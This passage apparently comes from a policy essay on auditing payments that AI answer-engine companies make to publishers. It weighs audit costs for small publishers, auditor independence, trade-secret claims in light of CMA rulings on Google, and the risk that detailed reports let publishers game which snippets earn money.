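A standard report would make audits easier. It could list how often the assistant retrieved, read and cited each page, how many of the page's contributions the company judged significant, and the rate the company paid. Publishers could then compare companies, and an auditor could trace a payment back to the logs.

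Cost is a serious objection for small publishers. If an audit cost $200,000, a site earning less than $1,000 from Google's pilot could never justify one, but a collective with 4,000 members could commission it for $50 each. The auditor would also have to stay independent. Brookings warns that most start-ups that track AI use for publishers depend on venture capital, and that large technology companies could buy them.

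Companies also want to protect trade secrets. The CMA accepted part of this argument when it dropped a requirement for Google to publish measurements of how accurate its answers are, partly because Google's competitors wouldn't have had to do the same. But secrecy is a better reason to limit publication than to prevent an audit, because an auditor could examine the formula in confidence and publish only the size of any error.

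Detailed reports could also help publishers manipulate the system. The CMA lets Google withhold information about ranking changes if disclosing it could lead to manipulation of search results. Conroy promotes Ceramic's reports as a way for publishers to optimise their pages for AI answers. A publisher that sees which snippets earn money can write more like them, whether or not the new text adds anything. Delayed totals for each page would reveal less than the scoring rules or a live feed of queries, but would still let a publisher dispute its bill.
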